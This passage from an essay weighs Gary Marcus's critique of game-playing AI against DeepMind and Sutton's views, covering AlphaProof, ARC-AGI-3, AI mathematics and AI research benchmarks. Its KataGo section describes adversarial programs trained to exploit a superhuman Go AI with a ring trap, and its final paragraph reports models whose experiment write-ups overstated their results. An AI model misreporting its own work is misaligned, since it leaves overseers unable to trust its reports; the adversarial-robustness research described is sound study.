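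DeepMind and its allies mainly argue that the pursuit of reward can produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, if the environment is rich enough. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. Their example from AI is AlphaZero, which was trained only to win. It still learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems. The same principle is their best answer to Marcus's argument about scope. They call Go "a simple environment" and expect the pursuit of reward to yield broader abilities in a more complicated one.

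They don't say which learning method would achieve this or how long it would take, which makes the claim very hard to test. *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a critique published by the technology site TechTalks, called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that they asserted it repeatedly instead of offering evidence.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, raised a more technical objection. Go has one clear goal, but most decisions involve several that conflict, and adding these up into one number can hide the best compromise. Suppose three plans score as follows for speed and safety (the numbers are invented):

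| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Someone who wants neither score to be very low would choose C, but an agent that maximises a weighted average never will. With equal weights, A and B both average 5 and C averages 4, and any other weighting raises the average of either A or B. A different formula could favour C, though Vamplew's team note that some priorities, such as putting safety strictly before speed, can't be reduced to a single number. They also argue that an agent which has only ever seen one reward has no basis for adapting when its goal changes. Marcus made a similar point when he said that AlphaGo Zero would probably need retraining to try to lose.

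### Evolution as a form of learning

Marcus thought that calling evolution a form of learning stretched the word too far. The argument for calling it learning is that evolution tries out variations over millions of generations and keeps those that survive, so inborn knowledge also comes from trial and error. If so, findings about infants don't show that engineers must code such knowledge by hand, since a large enough learning process might produce it.

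Marcus called this reply one of the weakest he had heard, and did not say who had made it. He wrote that if any change over time counts as learning, then the formation of rocks does too.

Marcus is right that the new label doesn't make a newborn ibex a blank slate. But the reply still has some force, because it addresses the origin of what an individual starts with, which Marcus's evidence does not. Marcus thought that if every AI system had to relearn everything, each would have to repeat much of a billion years of evolution. A company that trains one system and then copies it has to do that work only once, though the amount of work could still be enormous.

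### Learning from experience

By 2025 David Silver, AlphaZero's lead researcher, had accepted an important part of Marcus's argument about scope. Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that game-playing agents and others like them "did not leap the gap" between simulations and reality. Making nearly the same distinction as Marcus had, they described simulations as closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and reality as open-ended, with many rewards that seem ill defined.

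Silver and Sutton disagree with Marcus about how to get from games to the real world. In their view, language models gained breadth by learning from human writing but lost AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. A system trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, but would have needed experiments to get further. They want agents that act in the world over months or years and learn from the consequences. If a user asked for help getting fitter, for instance, the system would build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then revise it if the user was unhappy.

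Sutton and Marcus both doubt that language models alone will be enough. Sutton objects that these models imitate people instead of learning from their own actions. Marcus thinks they lack explicit symbols and reliable models of the world, and he would build both in.

The biggest difficulty for Silver and Sutton's plan is the speed of feedback. AlphaZero played millions of chess games within hours, while a fitness plan may take three months to show results. Measurable rewards can also differ from the real goal. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as a reward for an agent that teaches languages, but a tutor can raise exam marks without making students much better at conversation. Feedback from users might correct this, but the agent would then depend on human judgement again.

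Silver has left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a company he founded, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to a March 2026 blog post, *Era of Experience*.

### Beyond the board

Hassabis's hopes for uses beyond games have changed little since 2017. In August, ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presented a video in which he still described the technology's purpose as curing diseases and advancing materials science and energy. He also warned that bad actors could misuse it.

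Some of the methods have found practical uses. Silver and Sutton cite the cooling of data centres as a success for reinforcement learning. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues that applied MuZero to video compression, where a program must decide how much data to use for each part of a video. Both tasks have a measurable result, so they are still fairly close to games.

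AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems, is a more ambitious case. It works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The "position" is whatever remains to be proved, a "move" is a step in the proof, and the program wins when Lean accepts the result. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, it might write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, then rewrite their sum as 2(*m* + *n*).

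AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, using Lean to check them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, and Silver and Sutton call AlphaProof the first program to win a medal at the contest. The programs worked under different conditions from the students, because people translated the problems into Lean and the programs took up to three days on some of them.

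Marcus reads AlphaProof as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or search. That description is fair, since a neural network suggests the steps and a checker designed by people applies the rules of logic. He described AlphaGo and its successors in much the same way in 2018. Silver and Sutton instead emphasise that AlphaProof produced about a thousand proofs of its own for every human one. Both accounts are accurate, so the program's medal isn't evidence for one over the other.

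AlphaProof is stronger evidence of how far the methods reach. Theorem proving falls outside the class of games on which Marcus expected AlphaZero's approach to work best, because it has no opponent and a step in a proof can introduce any of infinitely many expressions. His conditions for that class were therefore too narrow. But AlphaProof still worked in a domain with the two features of closed domains that matter most for learning by trial and error: the rules of logic are fixed, and Lean clearly accepts or rejects each proof.

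## What happens when the rules change or run out

Marcus expects skill at a game to break down in unfamiliar conditions, while his opponents expect better learning to make it hold up. He also expects game-playing methods to falter in fields without fixed rules and automatic scoring, where his opponents expect them to spread. The evidence that most undercuts DeepMind's side on unfamiliar conditions came from Go itself.

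### The hole in KataGo's game

KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and is stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although the adversary was not good at Go in general.

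In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) trained the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that this particular opponent would answer badly. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time it began to win consistently. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

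The first trick the adversary found exploited a technicality about when to pass, and the researchers blocked it with a few lines of code. With further training, the adversary found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then slowly surrounds the group. KataGo rates the ring as nearly impossible to capture until it is too late to save.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has a plausible explanation. A group's safety depends partly on its liberties, the empty points next to its stones. KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, so it may count liberties by passing running totals along a chain of stones. In a ring, those totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and greatly overestimates the group's safety. Large rings are so rare in ordinary games that training rarely corrected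 the mistake. If Wu is right, convolution, which Marcus credited with part of AlphaGo Zero's strength, also helped cause this weakness.

More search made KataGo less vulnerable, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million continuations per move. With no further training, the same adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6% of games and ELF OpenGo in 4%. Those rates are low, but the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against these programs.

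Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus concluded that nobody can be sure such systems will apply what they have learned to new circumstances, however good they look. He saw the same problem in driverless cars and chatbots.

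The defeats support his argument better than the Breakout tests did, because nobody changed the game and KataGo was clearly excellent at it. They don't show that KataGo plays badly in unfamiliar positions generally. The adversary needed hundreds of millions of training steps to find the weakness, and a human champion who could never learn from a loss might have weaknesses too. Still, it is hard to imagine a champion losing 14 games to an amateur in the same way.

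Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried training on hand-made ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network that did not use convolution. Some of these defences stopped the old attack, but a newly trained adversary beat each one, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The failure of the network without convolution suggests that Wu's explanation is incomplete. No better defence appears to have come out since, so the weakness probably remains in late 2026.

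KataGo is also evidence against Marcus. In 2018 he thought AlphaGo Zero would probably need retraining to play on a board of a different size. A single KataGo network plays on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, and under several sets of scoring rules, because Wu varied both during self-play. So these methods can handle a change of rules if training includes it. But KataGo played poorly when it faced rings, which were almost absent from its training.

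### Illegal moves in chess

By 2025 Marcus had turned from game-playing programs to large language models, which learn by predicting text. In his essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he uses chess to argue that these systems lack world models. An ordinary chess program has one because it records which piece is on each square and updates the record after each move.

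Marcus's evidence is that language models make illegal chess moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried to do that in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to move a pinned pawn, which would have exposed its own king. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist whom Marcus had asked to test o3, forced illegal moves from it after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus argues that the models can copy the opening from the many games they have read, but soon reach positions that appear in none of them. Because they have no model of the board, he says, they then can't tell which moves are possible.

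In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probes were nearly always right. When the team edited that activity to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This shows that the model was using the information as well as storing it.

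Marcus called the Othello finding the only solid result of its kind and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated it in a more complicated game. Adam Karvonen had done so for chess a year earlier, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained a small model to predict the next character in written records of games. Probes recovered the positions of the pieces, and editing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves.

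These were small networks trained on only one game, so they show what this kind of training can produce, but not what ChatGPT has inside it. An internal model can also be patchy. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding of the World* covered a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. Its directions were almost perfect until the researchers closed 1% of the streets, when its accuracy fell to 67%. Marcus's claim that language models have no world models at all is too strong, but the ones they have can be reliable only in familiar situations.

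Language models were still weak at chess in July 2026, when *ChessBench* (2026), a test of their play, put them at novice level. Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, chose a legal move only 8% of the time, and 73% of the time when the test supplied a list of the legal moves. In a summary of the results, Claude itself attributed the poor play to the lack of an adequate internal board. The jump to 73% supports that explanation, but more than a quarter of the model's moves were still illegal with the list, so something else must also have been going wrong.

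Results also vary oddly between models. In 2023 Acher estimated that an older OpenAI model played at about 1750 Elo, the level of a decent club player, when asked to continue games written in plain notation, though it made an illegal move in about one game in six. *ChessBench*'s July results predate GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that did very well that September in games it had never seen.

Marcus dismisses success at games as uninformative but treats failure at them as a serious defect. There is a reasonable argument for this, though it may look unfair. Failure in an easy setting is a warning about harder ones, even though success there reveals little about them. Chess has fixed rules that thousands of web pages explain, so a system that can't keep track of a chessboard seems unlikely to keep track of a business or a battlefield.

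Chess isn't just an easier version of other tasks. In 2026 language models proved major theorems, which, like chess, requires keeping track of many interlocking facts. Their failure at chess was a poor guide to what they could do elsewhere, just as Marcus had said of success. And if failure at a simple game counts against a system, later success at that kind of game must count at least somewhat in its favor.

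### Games without instructions

The best test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

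The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols. The games assume only basic notions such as lasting objects, simple geometry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. These assumptions are close to Marcus's own list of what to build into a machine. The games are partly open-ended by the definition central to this dispute, because players don't get the rules or the measure of success in advance. But they are also tiny, and each has a definite winning state.

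The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level a player completes,

score = (human baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight.

The claim that "humans score 100%" refers to capable players. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it ranked the people who had completed the level by number of actions and used someone slightly better than the middle as the human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would score about 48%.

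At launch, no leading model reached 1%. Scores then rose very fast, but they depend heavily on the "harness", the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its actions. The foundation's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next, condensing it when it gets long.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
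|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later standard-harness scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two used different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, scores still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% over those two months, a very large increase.

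A harness can supply human knowledge, which would matter for Marcus's argument. In the foundation's example, a harness that researchers had tailored to a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games. It only lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as people playing the games can.

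A bigger worry is that companies could have trained newer models on thousands of invented games resembling ARC-AGI-3. The foundation believes that models had absorbed, by accident or design, a good deal of practice on its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, correctly used those puzzles' numbering of colours without being told it. The foundation made such training harder by keeping the test games private and unlike the public ones, but it can't rule it out. The skill is also far from universal, as ARC Prize's *Results* lists several capable models from the same autumn with scores below 10%.

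Even so, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a serious problem for the view that AI's skill at games collapses when the game is new. Marcus had faulted AlphaZero for being unable to pick up a new game's rules as people do, but GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Astra's method fits Marcus's argument better. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, with the mechanics written as logical rules and its own shorthand for tracking the state. Marcus has called for symbols and world models like these, but he wanted engineers to build them in. Zeng, Wang and colleagues had done roughly that in July. Their harness, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what they saw and plan inside it. Two months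 later Astra was producing symbolic models without that harness, much as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The other disagreement is about work beyond games, where AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In September 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. It proved that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

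After OpenAI released a large batch of further results on 6 October, Marcus (2026) responded in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Or it might only be a clever use of Lean, the proof-checking language, and machine-generated training data in a verifiable domain, where a program can check answers automatically, "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the system's design, its training or how often it failed, so outsiders could not tell which description was right.

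Some people who take the recent progress seriously support this distinction. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in its paper that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics offers both. A proof checker can verify a proof whether or not anyone understands it. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported mathematicians saying that they weren't learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution.

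Others are impatient with such distinctions. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled that 20 years earlier even sceptics in his field would have treated an AI solving a million-dollar mathematics problem as the time to panic. He accused sceptics of a "neverending shell game" in which, each time AI does something they said it couldn't, they say nobody ever doubted it and name something else.

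Aaronson was writing about sceptics in general, and the charge only partly fits Marcus. In 2020 Marcus published questions that the language model GPT-2 got wrong, as a sign that the field should invest in other approaches. GPT-3 answered most of them, so he published new ones, and GPT-4 answered most of those. He has been more consistent about games. AlphaProof had already shown that his 2018 conditions were too narrow, but mathematics with a proof checker still counts as closed under the distinction that he and Davis drew in 2019. The weakness of his October remark is that he didn't name a result that would count as general.

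### Research with slower feedback

AI research is a harder test than proving theorems because assessing an idea may take days of expensive experiments, and nobody knows in advance which ideas are worth trying. Two studies from October 2026 reached quite different results.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested judgement in choosing experiments. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that coding skill wouldn't decide the outcome. They also recruited 24 human experts, and Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. By this measure, models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

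In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) challenged models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without matching the human method, but they already knew of it, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent.

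Opus 5.5 is newer than either of the two models that failed Epoch's test, so a few months of progress may explain some of the gap. The tasks also differ in a way that matters to Marcus, since a researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment and still never have the idea that makes a new method work.

Both studies stayed close to automatic scoring, since a program can measure how well a training method performs. In Epoch's test, those measurements also showed that the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. A reader of a business plan or a policy proposal would have no such score to check its claims against.
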